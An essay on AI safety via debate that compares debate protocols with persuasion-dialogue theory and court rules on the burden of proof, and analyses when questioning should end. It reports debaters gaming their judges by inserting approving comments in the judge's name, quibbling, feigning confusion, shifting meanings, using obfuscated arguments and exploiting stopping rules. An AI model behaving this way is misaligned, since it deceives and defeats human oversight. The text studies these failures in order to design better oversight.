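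None of these studies varied whether the judge could see the source. Judges saw the whole problem in the studies of May, July and August 2026, while the strongest earlier results for debate came from tasks that hid the story from the judge. Elasky and colleagues note that debate had less of an advantage in the earlier work when the judge could also read the passage. Comparing across studies is risky because the models, tasks and instructions also changed. It is also unclear how assigning the sides affects accuracy, since Carro and colleagues measured only persuasion.

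The effect of the burden of proof is also unknown, because none of these experiments gave the same debates both to a judge who expects the proposer to prove a solution right and to a judge who expects the critic to prove it wrong. Elasky and colleagues removed the demand for a failing input along with three other instructions, and Kenton and colleagues never removed the rule about unproved theorems.

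## Persuasion dialogues in argumentation theory, and how AI debate differs

Philosophers were writing rules for how two people should argue long before anyone proposed AI debate. Medieval scholars studied such rules, and *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) traces the modern subject to two publications by the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970 and 1971. Hamblin proposed keeping a public record of each speaker's commitments, which are the statements the speaker has accepted and may have to defend or withdraw.

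A speaker can be committed to a claim he doesn't believe. A defendant who knows he is guilty may plead not guilty, and his innocence then goes on the record as one of his commitments. Anyone can check that record against what he said, even though nobody else can inspect his beliefs.

The rules of a dialogue depend on its purpose. Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) classifies dialogues by their goals. In a persuasion dialogue, the speakers try to resolve a difference of opinion. In a negotiation they look for a deal, in a deliberation they choose what to do, and in an inquiry they try to add to what is known. An information-seeking dialogue passes knowledge from one person to another, and a quarrel is a substitute for a physical fight. A conversation can move between types. For example, two friends deliberating about a route may start a persuasion dialogue if they disagree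 about whether a bridge is open.

In the simplest persuasion dialogue, a proponent defends a statement and an opponent doubts it. The opponent does not have to believe the statement is false.

### An argument about a car

Most systems give the speakers five main moves.

| Move | Effect on the speaker's commitments | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a statement | Adds the statement | Question it, claim the opposite or concede it |
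| Question why | None | Give an argument or retract the statement |
| Argue for a statement | Adds the reasons | Question or concede a reason, or in some systems give a counterargument |
| Concede a statement | Adds the statement | None |
| Retract a statement | Removes the statement | None |

In Prakken's running example, Paul tells Olga that his car is safe. The next table shows how each turn of their argument changes the record.

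| Turn | Paul's commitments | Olga's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul claims that his car is safe | Adds "the car is safe" | |
| 2. Olga asks why | | |
| 3. Paul answers that it has an airbag | Adds "it has an airbag" | |
| 4. Olga agrees about the airbag but claims that the car is not safe | | Adds "it has an airbag" and "the car is not safe" |
| 5. Paul asks why not | | |
| 6. Olga cites newspaper reports of airbags going off without cause | | Adds "newspapers reported this" |
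| 7. Paul accepts that they did, but says newspapers are unreliable about technology | Adds "newspapers reported this" and "newspapers are unreliable" | |
| 8. Olga says that the car's top speed is very high | | Adds "the top speed is very high" |
| 9. Paul withdraws his claim | Removes "the car is safe" | |

After Olga's question in turn 2, Paul must either support his claim or withdraw it. Olga faces the same choice in turn 5, but only because she has made a claim of her own. If she had just doubted Paul's claim, she would have had nothing to defend. After turn 8, Paul could question what she says about the car's speed or argue against it, but he gives up.

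Paul stops claiming that the car is safe, which is enough for Olga to win the argument about his claim. She has not won the argument about her own claim that the car is unsafe, because Paul never accepts it.

Olga also never answers his point about newspapers. Prakken notes that, strictly speaking, a speaker's only obligation is to make a legal move on their turn. Many systems let speakers put off a reply, and if Olga's argument about speed succeeds, she may never need to defend the newspapers.

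### Stricter and looser records

An influential early system, published by the philosopher Jim Mackenzie in 1979, treats silence as consent. When Paul makes a claim, it goes on Olga's record as well as his own, and stays on hers until she challenges it. Christiano's judging rule and OpenAI's instructions to judges are similar in that both let a judge credit a claim the opponent did not challenge. The system also lets one speaker demand that the other resolve a contradiction in their own record.

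In Walton and Krabbe's permissive persuasion dialogue, speakers have to defend what they assert but not what they concede. If Olga concedes that the car has an airbag, Paul can use this in his argument, but he cannot ask her to prove it.

In this system, each speaker must also concede or challenge every reason the other gives, including unstated ones. Paul's argument assumes that an airbag makes a car safe. If Olga accepts this and also accepts that the car has an airbag, her record implies that the car is safe, so she must concede Paul's claim or take back one of those concessions. Speakers can retract a statement, but not one that still follows from the rest of their record.

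Walton and Krabbe's rigorous persuasion dialogue has a narrower purpose. The speakers work out what follows logically from commitments they already have, without bringing in new reasons about the world. It therefore resembles the logical games of Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz, described below.

### How the dialogue ends

In pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of argument, people hold a "critical discussion" to settle a dispute by reasoning. At the end, the proponent must give up the thesis if the defence has failed, and the opponent must give up the doubt if it has succeeded. Krabbe (1999) points out that every successful critical discussion therefore ends with at least one retraction.

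Walton and Krabbe's permissive system has a fixed number of turns. The proponent wins if the opponent has conceded the claim by the end, and the opponent wins if the proponent has retracted it. If neither has happened, nobody wins.

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) instead defines a dialogue as over when the person whose turn it is has no legal move. Prakken doubts this happens often in practice, because people can keep learning new things and a stubborn opponent can ask for a reason for every reason given. Most real arguments end because the speakers agree to stop or somebody stops them. He therefore wanted a rule for determining who is winning at any point in the dialogue.

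His rule counts a move as "in" if the other speaker has conceded it or if every attack on it has failed. Otherwise the move is "out". After turn 7, nobody has answered Paul's point about newspapers, so it is in and Olga's newspaper argument is out. The airbag argument therefore supports Paul's claim, and he is winning. In turn 8, Olga attacks the airbag argument again by mentioning the car's speed. Paul has not answered yet, so his claim is out and Olga is winning.

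This closely resembles the school-debating rule that Demski rejected because it rewards whoever speaks last. Prakken's stricter systems avoid that problem by giving the turn to whoever is losing, so the last speaker wins only because the other could not reply or chose not to.

These stricter systems also require every move to be relevant, meaning that an attack must change who is winning. Once Olga has given her newspaper argument, she is ahead and has to stop. A looser version lets her add the argument about speed straight away, and Paul must then answer both. Prakken thinks the looser version suits settings such as parliamentary debate, where speakers cannot reply to each other immediately.

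Neither version stops an opponent from asking "why?" forever. Prakken describes two remedies in his 2006 review. The speakers can start from a set of facts that neither may dispute, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever questioned a statement has to argue against it.

Prakken also proved that his rule for naming a winner agrees with logic if the dialogue is finite, nobody has conceded or retracted anything, and the speakers have made every counterargument their combined statements allow. The proponent is then winning exactly when the statements the speakers have successfully defended support the original claim.

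The theorem concerns what follows from the speakers' statements, not whether those statements are true. If Paul and Olga both wrongly think the car has an airbag, neither will question that claim. An AI debate can go wrong in the same way when the debaters share a mistake and the judge cannot spot it.

### Arguing about the burden of proof

Speakers may also disagree about which of them has to give reasons. Paul might say that because his car passed an inspection last month, Olga should have to explain why it is unsafe. Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005), in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof*, extended the rules of persuasion dialogue so that speakers can argue about this as well.

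They observed that such disputes are often about the exact form of a rule. Paul may take the rule to be that a car is safe if it has passed inspection, unless it has since been in an accident. Olga may think the rule covers only cars that have passed inspection and have not been in an accident. The two rules sound alike, but under Paul's version Olga has to show there was an accident, while under hers Paul has to show there was not.

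*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) made it possible to assign the burden of proof separately for each premise of an argument. Premises in the model are ordinary premises, assumptions or exceptions. Paul might have to support the ordinary premise that his car passed the inspection. The assumption that the inspector was qualified could stand until Olga questioned it, and Olga would have to show an exception, such as an accident.

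The model also applies a proof standard to each issue, which determines how strong the case for a statement must be. Under a low standard, one good argument for the car's safety might be enough, while a higher one would also require Paul's arguments to outweigh Olga's. Gordon and colleagues let the burden and the standard change between stages of the dialogue. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) builds on this work with four standards based on legal practice.

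Some AI debates already assign the burden of proof by premise, although less systematically. Kenton and colleagues, for example, required Alice to prove advanced theorems but not ordinary ones. They fixed this burden in advance, so neither debater could argue about it. With Carneades, the designers could also set a separate rule for Bob's objections.

### Winning once and being able to win every time

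The closest relative of AI debate in this literature is dialogical logic, which Lorenzen and Lorenz developed to explain logic through games between two players. A proponent states a thesis and an opponent challenges it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) sets out the rules for each kind of statement:

- If a player says "A and B", the challenger chooses which of the two the player must state.
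- If a player says "A or B", the player chooses which to state.
- If a player says "if A, then B", the challenger states A and the player must then state B.

The proponent may state a basic fact only if the opponent has already stated it, which prevents the proponent from winning by introducing new facts. A player who cannot move loses, so whoever makes the last move wins, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*.

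An opponent can lose by challenging the wrong part of a thesis, even when the thesis is not logically valid. For example, "p, and if p, then p" is not valid, because p might be false. If the opponent challenges the second half, "if p, then p", she has to state p, which allows the proponent to repeat it and win. If she challenges the first half instead, the proponent cannot state p and loses.

A proponent can also lose when defending a valid thesis. "Either (p and q) or (if p, then p)" is valid because "if p, then p" is always true. But if the proponent chooses to defend "p and q", the opponent asks for p and wins.

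A thesis is valid if the proponent has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does, so a single game does not show whether the thesis is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason to distinguish winning a game from validity. Every game ends after finitely many moves, so we can always find out who won, but no general procedure can decide whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid.

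The formula in the 2018 debate proposal also describes a winning strategy, since it requires Alice to have a statement that survives every reply. But a debate transcript records only one game. In the debate about the eight numbers, Bob would have lost if he had challenged Alice's correct subtotal instead of the wrong one, even though her total was false.

In an obfuscated argument, Bob has a winning strategy in principle but no practical way to find it, so having one is not enough. Someone training AI systems has to deal with this difficulty, though logicians can ignore it when they define validity.

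The comparison with Lorenzen and Lorenz is also imperfect because the players in their games never check facts about the world. Jaakko Hintikka's related games are closer to AI debate in this respect. The players make similar choices about "and" and "or", but the winner depends on whether the basic statement they reach is true. When a judge ends the dispute over the eight numbers by adding 6 and 15, her check decides the winner, as the truth of the basic statement does in Hintikka's games.

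*Argumentation Without Arguments* (2010) distinguishes dialogues between genuine agents from games that calculate what follows from a body of information, in which the players are "just metaphors". Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* organises the field's history around a similar distinction between inference and dialogue. AI debate draws on both, since its complexity theorems assume perfect players and its experiments use real ones.

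### Who has to be persuaded

Paul and Olga are trying to change each other's minds. In AI debate, the judge's beliefs matter instead, so Carro and colleagues measured them both before and after the debate. When debate is used for training, changing the judge's mind is only a means of getting the debaters to acquire traits such as honesty, as Buhl and colleagues explain.

*Commitment, Types of Dialogue & Fallacies* distinguishes debate from critical discussion because each side in a debate wants to persuade an audience or a referee, and an argument may do that without being very rational. Parliamentary rules, for example, may allow emotional speeches of doubtful relevance.

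But argumentation theorists have also studied dialogues with a judge. Prakken distinguishes pure persuasion, in which the speakers' own commitments decide the outcome, from conflict resolution, in which someone else can decide it, as when a court convicts a suspect who never admits guilt. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) adds a neutral adjudicator who can rule on the burden of proof and then decides the dispute.

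Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game of the 1990s was designed for a step before the trial. The parties concede what they can, which leaves a list of disputed issues for the court to decide. Recursive debate also narrows a dispute for a judge, but usually gives her one claim instead of a list.

The judge in an AI debate can be as active as a participant in a dialogue. *The Oversight Game* (2025) contrasts debate, where the human is a passive judge, with a game in which the human is a player. That description of debate fits the 2018 proposal, but the judges at New York University questioned the debaters and decided when to stop.

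A more important difference is that the judge in an AI debate has to decide for herself whether one argument defeats another, often on a subject she does not understand. In Prakken's systems, an underlying logic determines this.

### Changing one's mind

In a critical discussion, a retraction is a sign of success. But under the 2018 debate rules, Alice loses if she changes her answer from Alaska to Hawaii, even if Hawaii is the best answer.

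Persuasion dialogues penalize and restrict retraction more than this contrast suggests. Prakken treats a persuasion dialogue between two people as a zero-sum game, so Paul loses when he withdraws his claim, even though the dialogue has achieved its purpose. In his 2005 systems, a speaker can retract a statement only after a challenge, and sometimes not even then. Prakken gives much the same reason as Irving and colleagues, that speakers who can retreat and try something else whenever they are in trouble may never settle anything.

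A person who loses an argument may still be glad to have learned something, but a debater rewarded in training only for winning has no such reason to concede. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the debater called Bob rarely conceded after the early stages. Some versions of debate reduce the pressure not to concede by letting a critic agree from the start or by returning the debaters to the original question after a claim fails. The mediation method of Jiang and colleagues is even closer to a critical discussion.

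### Enforcing consistency

A record of commitments makes some contradictions easy to catch. Prakken considers rules that forbid a speaker from making contradictory commitments or from challenging a statement they have accepted. The rules can instead allow contradictions and let the opponent exploit them with a move that means "you said it yourself".

Strict rules can disadvantage a speaker who is right. Suppose Paul supports a premise with one reason, then with a better one when Olga questions the first. Later he realises that the first reason was false and that saying so would answer Olga's newest argument. The rules don't let him say so while he is still committed to that reason. They don't let him withdraw it either, because withdrawing it would not change who is winning and would therefore be irrelevant. Prakken gives a similar formal example in which the proponent deserves to win but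 has no winning strategy.

A record also doesn't stop debaters from changing what a term means, as they did with "the iceberg's displacement" in the OpenAI debates, because their written statements need not contradict each other. The OpenAI team relied instead on questioning saved copies of the debaters.

Prakken's systems cannot easily represent questioning of this kind, because each move has to show which earlier move it answers. He gives the example of a witness who says a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether it was the summer holiday, and only then whether all students are away in summer. The questions work because the witness cannot see where they are leading. OpenAI's method hides the later debate from the one answering, so the questioner can be direct.

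### What a failed defence shows

When Paul withdraws his claim, it is still open whether the car is safe. Some burdens of proof work this way, leaving an unproved statement open. With stronger burdens, failing to prove a statement means that its opposite stands. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a person may stay undecided about the car under the weaker kind of burden, but she has to treat it as unsafe under the stronger kind.

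In AI debate, the rule for who gets the reward can differ from the rule for what the user concludes. For example, Bob may win the reward because Alice could not defend her answer, while the user draws no conclusion about whether her answer was false.

In an argument from ignorance, someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it. In *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation*, Walton does not regard these arguments as always fallacious, and he discusses them alongside the question of when to close a persuasion dialogue. If Paul has looked under the bonnet and found no engine, he can reasonably conclude that there is none. A judge who suspects that an argument is obfuscated has no such search to rely on.

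The two traditions also treat doubt differently. Olga can remain unconvinced without saying what is wrong with Paul's argument, and she can keep asking him for reasons. A critic in the classic AI debate protocols can do neither, although prover-estimator debate lets Bob express his doubt as a probability.

A successful defence does not prove much by itself either. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), which tested debate on questions about images, warns that a model can follow the instructions and defend its answer while being deceptive and plainly wrong. An eloquent model may also mislead the judge by describing things that are not in the picture.

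### Players who look for loopholes

When people argue, the rules do not have to cover everything. Prakken suggested that people can follow informal conventions, such as not challenging too much or retracting too quickly. He expected that self-interested software would need stricter rules, because it would "explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing". Training by debate makes this problem worse, since it rewards any behaviour that wins. For example, Alice learned to add comments in the judge's name to her solutions.

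One response is to make honesty a rule. Researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool designed dialogues in which a speaker may claim only what its own beliefs support. A "confident" speaker needs some argument for the claim, and a "careful" speaker must also have no stronger argument against it. These rules resemble the definition of an honest debater, but enforcing them requires access to the speaker's beliefs. The judge in an AI debate has only the transcript, so the designers must give debaters an incentive to be honest.

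Even speakers who obey such rules may fail to settle a question. Prakken describes a case in which one speaker has a good argument for p, and the other believes p is false but has weaker grounds. The first speaker claims p and the second claims the opposite. The rules then allow the first speaker only to ask why. The second answers by repeating its belief as the reason, and a ban on repetition ends the dialogue before the first speaker can present the better argument.

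Li and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work on debate as designing rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. Prakken's systems set similar rules for dialogues in general, and parts of them could be useful in AI debate. In OpenAI's free debates, judges found it hard to remember which questions the debaters had answered. If every statement were labelled as a claim, question, argument, concession or retraction, and linked to the statement it replied to, a program could track what was unanswered and who was ahead.

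The program would still need the judge to decide whether each reply was any good. Prakken acknowledges that his definition of relevance depends only on the structure of a dialogue. The argument "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could count as relevant if made at the right point. A trained debater could learn to produce replies that fit the structure but have no merit, and the program would record them as answers until the opponent attacked them.

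## Should questioning stop when a debater cannot meet its burden?

Suppose Alice argues that a town can safely reopen an old footbridge. She says that a laboratory has tested the cables, but when Bob asks for the results, she cannot produce them. Four things may follow:

- Questioning about the tests ends, and the debate moves on to something else.
- The point counts against Alice. The judge treats her claim about the cables as unsupported or takes points off her score.
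- Alice loses the debate.
- The debaters return to the main question, and Alice may try to show in some other way that the bridge is safe.

"Questioning should stop" can mean several things, which differ greatly in severity. A judge may end the questions about the cables only because she is short of time, without deciding whether the tests took place. A more severe outcome is that Alice loses the debate, which means Bob wins even if his own answer is also wrong. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk, lists as an open challenge how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that still pushes the model in the right direction.

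### What existing protocols do after a failure

A protocol can combine these consequences, for example by taking points from Alice and then returning to the main question.

| Protocol | Consequence of a failure | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 proposal | Left to the judge | Abandoning an answer loses the debate |
| First-falsehood rule | Debate lost | Applies to any statement the judge thinks is false |
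| Christiano's rule | Debate lost | The challenged claim takes up all the remaining time |
| Demski's scored turns | Point scored | The debate continues until a random ending |
| OpenAI's 2019 rules | Debate lost | Applies to the claim in the last round |
| OpenAI's later return rule | Point scored, then return to the main question | The debater may support the answer differently |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Debate lost | Applies if the disputed step is wrong |
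| Prover-estimator debate | Point scored | The number of rounds is fixed |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Debate lost | Alice loses at once if she fails the sensitivity check |
| NYU debates with human judges | Left to the judge | She may ask again, move on or end the debate |
| Kenton and colleagues' training | Debate lost | Applies if Alice relies on an advanced theorem without proving it |
| Jiang and colleagues' mediation | Return to the main question | A model may adopt the other answer without penalty |
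| Persuasion dialogues | Questioning on the point ends | The speaker retracts the claim, and loses only if it was the main one |

Many protocols in which a single failure decides the debate assume that an honest debater almost never fails. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, an honest Alice writes out every step correctly, so Bob should find a wrong step only if she is dishonest.

The design Bowman describes penalizes mistakes less. Because debaters' rewards depend on the judge's confidence, a failed answer reduces a debater's reward only to the extent that it lowers that confidence.

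### Reasons to stop

Because the judge's time is limited, every question about the cables leaves less time for the rest of the bridge. This is a good reason to stop asking about a point when the questions are making no progress. It is not a reason to decide the point against Alice, and it justifies ending the debate only if she has no other way to defend her answer.

Repetition is a better reason to stop asking. If Bob asks for the results a third time and Alice gives the same reply, the judge learns almost nothing. But if the only consequence is that the questions end, Alice could avoid answering by repeating herself until the judge moves on. The judge should therefore also stop counting the tests in her favor, just as *Writeup* would not let a debater use a claim it had evaded.

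Stopping at a failure may also give a clearer training signal. If a long debate ends in a single verdict, the debater cannot easily learn which of its many statements lost it the reward. If the debate ends as soon as Alice fails to produce the test results, the reason for her loss is obvious.

But the signal also affects what debaters say and ask. Alice can avoid losing by making fewer claims, as the first speaker does in the mock debate in Demski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020). Bob can win by asking questions that are hard to answer, whether or not they expose an error. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to quibble about the wording of problems even without a rule that ended the debate at the first failure, and such a rule would reward quibbling more.

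### Reasons to continue

Honest debaters fail too, and at NYU they sometimes left out important evidence. How strongly a failure counts against a debater depends on what the debater failed to do. If a laboratory had tested the cables, there would probably be a report, so Alice's inability to produce one is good evidence against her. But Bob's failure to find the false step in an obfuscated argument is almost no evidence against him.

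A debater may also fail to prove a claim that does not matter, such as the claim about a second woman in the NYU debate about a shooting. The judge could have avoided her wrong verdict by asking what would follow if that claim were false.

The question itself may be unfair. If Bob asks how long Alice has known that the cables were unsafe, any direct answer concedes that they were. If he asks whether they are "sound", he might mean that they have no broken strands or that they can carry a crowd, so Alice may answer one question and appear to have failed to answer the other.

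This is a reason to let Alice ask for a clearer question, but not indefinitely, because dishonest debaters in the OpenAI experiments also pretended not to understand. A judge could ask Bob to reword the question once and say what kind of answer would satisfy him. If Alice still does not answer, the judge has better grounds for treating the claim as unsupported.

### How many of the losers would be honest

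An invented example shows how these objections affect the error rate. A judge questions a debater who is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. An honest debater fails a question 20% of the time, and a dishonest one fails 60% of the time.

Out of 100 honest and 100 dishonest debaters, 20 honest and 60 dishonest ones will fail the first question. If the debate ends there, 20 of the 80 losers are honest, or 25%. Suppose the judge instead asks two questions and rules against a debater only for failing both. If the failures are independent, 4 honest and 36 dishonest debaters lose, so 10% of the losers are honest. With three questions and three failures, the share is about 4%. After n independent failures in a row, it is

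0.2ⁿ / (0.2ⁿ + 0.6ⁿ) = 1 / (1 + 3ⁿ).

The stricter requirement also lets more dishonest debaters avoid losing. Of the 100, 40 avoid it if one failure is enough to lose, 64 if it takes two, and about 78 if it takes three. This matters in training, where a debater gains from honesty only if honesty makes it less likely to lose. A dishonest debater is 40 percentage points more likely to lose than an honest one if one failure is enough, 32 points if it takes two, and about 21 if it takes three. In this example, the one-failure rule wrongly defeats more honest debaters than the other two rules, but it also gives the strongest incentive to be honest. A developer might accept it for training but not for a verdict on whether the bridge is safe.

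The judge must also count the questions a debater answers well. Suppose she asks up to five questions and the debater loses at the first failure. About 67 of the 100 honest debaters will lose, along with 99 of the dishonest ones, so 40% of the losers are honest. A debater who answers two questions correctly and fails the third is 57% likely to be honest, but this rule ignores the two correct answers.

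The table shows the share of honest debaters among those who fail every question. This share falls quickly as more questions are asked only if the failures are independent. If the second question rewords the first, a debater who failed the first will fail again for the same reason.

| Invented condition | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent questions | 25% | 10% | 4% |
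| Each later question has a 50% chance of repeating the first | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| Every later question repeats the first | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A hostile questioner raises honest failures to 50% | 45% | 41% | 37% |
| A hostile questioner raises honest failures to 70% | 54% | 58% | 61% |

The second failure can even increase the share of honest debaters among those who lose. Suppose a misunderstood word makes every honest debater who fails the first question fail the next one too, while dishonest debaters' failures stay independent. After two failures, 20 honest and 36 dishonest debaters have lost, and the honest share has risen from 25% to 36%.

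The last two rows show what happens if a dishonest opponent chooses the questions and knows where an honest debater is weak. If honest debaters fail 50% of the time, the judge still has more than a one in three chance of being wrong after three failures. If they fail 70% of the time, more often than dishonest debaters, each further failure makes the judge more likely to be wrong.

An opponent can have a similar effect by choosing which answers the judge sees. Suppose it questions a saved copy ten times, as *Writeup* allows, and each reply from an honest copy has an independent 20% chance of failing. The opponent will then get at least one failure from an honest copy 89% of the time, and almost always from a dishonest one. If the judge sees only a failed reply, 47% of the debaters who appear to fail are honest. She could correct for this if the rules required the opponent to say how many times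 it had asked.

Questioning both debaters helps more. Suppose exactly one of them is honest, and the judge asks each an equally hard question and rules only if one of them fails. Only the honest debater fails in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of debates, and only the dishonest debater fails in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. She is wrong in 8 of every 56 verdicts, or 14%, instead of 25%. In the remaining 44% of debates, both fail or neither does, and she has to ask something else. The improvement again depends on the failures being independent and the questions being equally fair to both debaters.

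### How courts end a case early

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for an issue to be worth deciding. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides the case, once all the evidence is in. If Alice has no test report or other evidence about the cables, she fails to meet the burden of production. If she has a report but the judge finds Bob's evidence against it more convincing, she fails to meet the burden of persuasion. When a court stops a trial early for lack of evidence, it is normally because one side has not met the burden of production.

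In England, a defendant can argue at the end of the prosecution's evidence that there is no case to answer. The Court of Appeal's *Regina v. Galbraith* (1981) sets out the test. A man had been fatally stabbed during a fight in the bar of a London yacht club, and George Galbraith said he had been downstairs. One witness described a man like him standing by with a knife, but did not pick him out at an identification parade. The doorman placed Galbraith in the bar but conceded that he might have confused him with another fair-haired man. The jury convicted Galbraith, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the trial judge had been right to leave the case to them.

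Under the test, the trial judge stops the case if there is no evidence that the defendant committed the crime, or if the evidence, "taken at its highest", is so weak that a properly directed jury could not properly convict. But if the strength of the evidence depends on whether a witness is reliable, the jury decides. Some judges had been stopping cases because they thought a conviction would be unsafe. The Court of Appeal rejected this because it encouraged judges to decide for themselves who was telling the truth.

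The judge of an AI debate could similarly ask whether Alice's claims, if all true, would be enough to establish her answer. If she has talked only about the cables, they would not be, because the deck might be rotten. The judge can see this without knowing anything about steel. However, the test does not detect false claims. An obfuscated argument passes it because the conclusion does follow if every step is true.

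English courts are also strict about when a judge may stop a case. In the Court of Appeal's *R. v N Ltd & Anor* (2008), two companies faced charges after a welder died while dismantling a platform over the Thames. The trial judge read the witness statements and ruled, before there was a jury, that there was no case to answer. The appeal judges ordered a new trial. They held that unless the parties agree on the facts, a judge has to wait until the prosecution has presented its evidence, because nobody knows until then exactly what the witnesses will say. Whoever took the statements may not have asked every relevant question. The NYU judges who gave a verdict after a single round took a similar risk.

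In American civil trials, a party can lose an issue without losing the case. Under *Rule 50* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, once a party has had a full hearing on an issue, the court may resolve it against that party if a reasonable jury would not have enough evidence to decide it in the party's favour. The court may then give judgment against the party, but only on a claim or defence that cannot succeed unless the party wins that issue. The judge in the debate about the shooting missed this distinction. She could have rejected the claim about the second woman and still considered the debater's other evidence.

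According to the 1991 committee notes, a court may act as soon as a party clearly cannot meet its burden of proof on an essential fact. But it should never do so before the party has been told that the fact is decisive and has had a chance to present evidence about it. In the footbridge debate, the judge would tell Alice that her case depends on the cables and let her offer any other evidence that they are safe. If she had none, the judge could end the debate. If her case did not depend on the cables, the judge would disregard the tests and return to the main question. This procedure answers the objection about irrelevant points and part of the objection about unfair questions, but it requires one more exchange.

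According to the same notes, a court may be wise to let the jury give its verdict before ruling on whether the evidence was sufficient. If the jury reaches the result the court would have ordered, no ruling is necessary, and if an appeal court later disagrees with a ruling, it may not have to order a new trial. Researchers could test stopping rules similarly by having the judge write down her verdict at the first failure and then finish the debate. The judges at NYU already stated their probabilities in every round, so the researchers would mainly need to record which answers had failed. None of the debate experiments described so far compared different consequences for the same failure.

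### Ending questions without deciding the point

A court can also cut questioning short without ruling against anyone. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 611(a), it exercises reasonable control over how and in what order lawyers question witnesses, in order to find the truth, avoid wasting time and protect witnesses from harassment. *Possible Amendment to Rule 611(a)* (Capra, 2021), a memo to the committee responsible for these rules, collects recent examples. One court curtailed a cross-examination after hours of largely irrelevant questions, and another ended one that had become "excessively cumulative and argumentative".

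This power has limits. Capra notes that a court would probably violate the rule if it barred cross-examination for no reason. According to a 1977 decision quoted in the Hawaii Rules of Evidence's *Rule 611 Commentary*, courts more often find an abuse of discretion when a judge is accused of unduly curbing questioning. The rule leaves control with the court, so a witness cannot end the questions by refusing to answer. An AI debate needs the same protection against a debater who stonewalls.

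Cullen O'Keefe's *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* (2020) directly compares AI debate with court proceedings, though it covers which arguments a judge should hear, not when she should stop. O'Keefe points out that evidence law and AI debate both deal with high-stakes arguments before fallible human judges. American courts generally admit evidence if it makes a relevant fact even slightly more or less probable. But under Rule 403, they may exclude it if the danger of misleading the jury, causing unfair prejudice or wasting time substantially outweighs its value.

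O'Keefe suggests training debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or having a mediator remove them before the judge reads the debate. This would have helped in the training study by Kenton and colleagues, where Alice added approving remarks in the judge's name. A mediator could delete those without understanding the mathematics. An argument that misleads through a subtle mistake is much harder to remove, because the mediator would need to know as much as the debaters.

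### Where the comparison with courts fails

In the comments on *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, one reader doubted that evidence law had developed to find the truth, since courts also have other purposes. O'Keefe replied that the rules of evidence mostly aim at truth and that other parts of the legal system serve the other purposes. For instance, time limits on bringing a case give people finality, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because society would rather punish too little than too much.

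The rules for ending a case early partly serve those other purposes, so they suit debate less well than the rules about misleading evidence do. When an English judge finds no case to answer, the defendant goes free, and nobody has to show who committed the crime. In a zero-sum debate, Bob is rewarded when Alice fails, even if he has shown nothing about the bridge. To follow the court more closely, the judge could decline to trust Alice's answer and also give Bob no reward for his. That might suit a person who wants advice, but in training it would reduce Bob's incentive to find Alice's mistakes.

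Courts also divide the work between a judge and a jury. The trial judge in Galbraith's case had to decide only whether a jury could properly convict. In most AI debates, the same judge decides whether the evidence is sufficient and whether to believe it, and can easily confuse the two questions. Designers could have a separate judge decide whether the evidence is sufficient, after seeing each debater's claims but not the attacks on their truth. A more basic difficulty is that the legal tests depend on what a reasonable jury could conclude, while debate is useful mainly for questions that the judge could not decide alone. Alice may have a correct answer that she cannot explain to the judge. A court can fairly treat that as a failure of proof, but a developer who did the same would be rejecting the answer they wanted to find.

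Finally, an AI debater encounters the stopping rule in thousands of training debates and gets more reward by exploiting it, whereas a witness usually encounters the court's rules only once. If the judge always drops a question after two evasive replies and draws no conclusion from them, the debater will learn to give two evasive replies. Courts can leave these decisions to a judge's discretion because a witness has little chance to practise against it, but a model in training can learn an AI judge's habits even if nobody has written them down.
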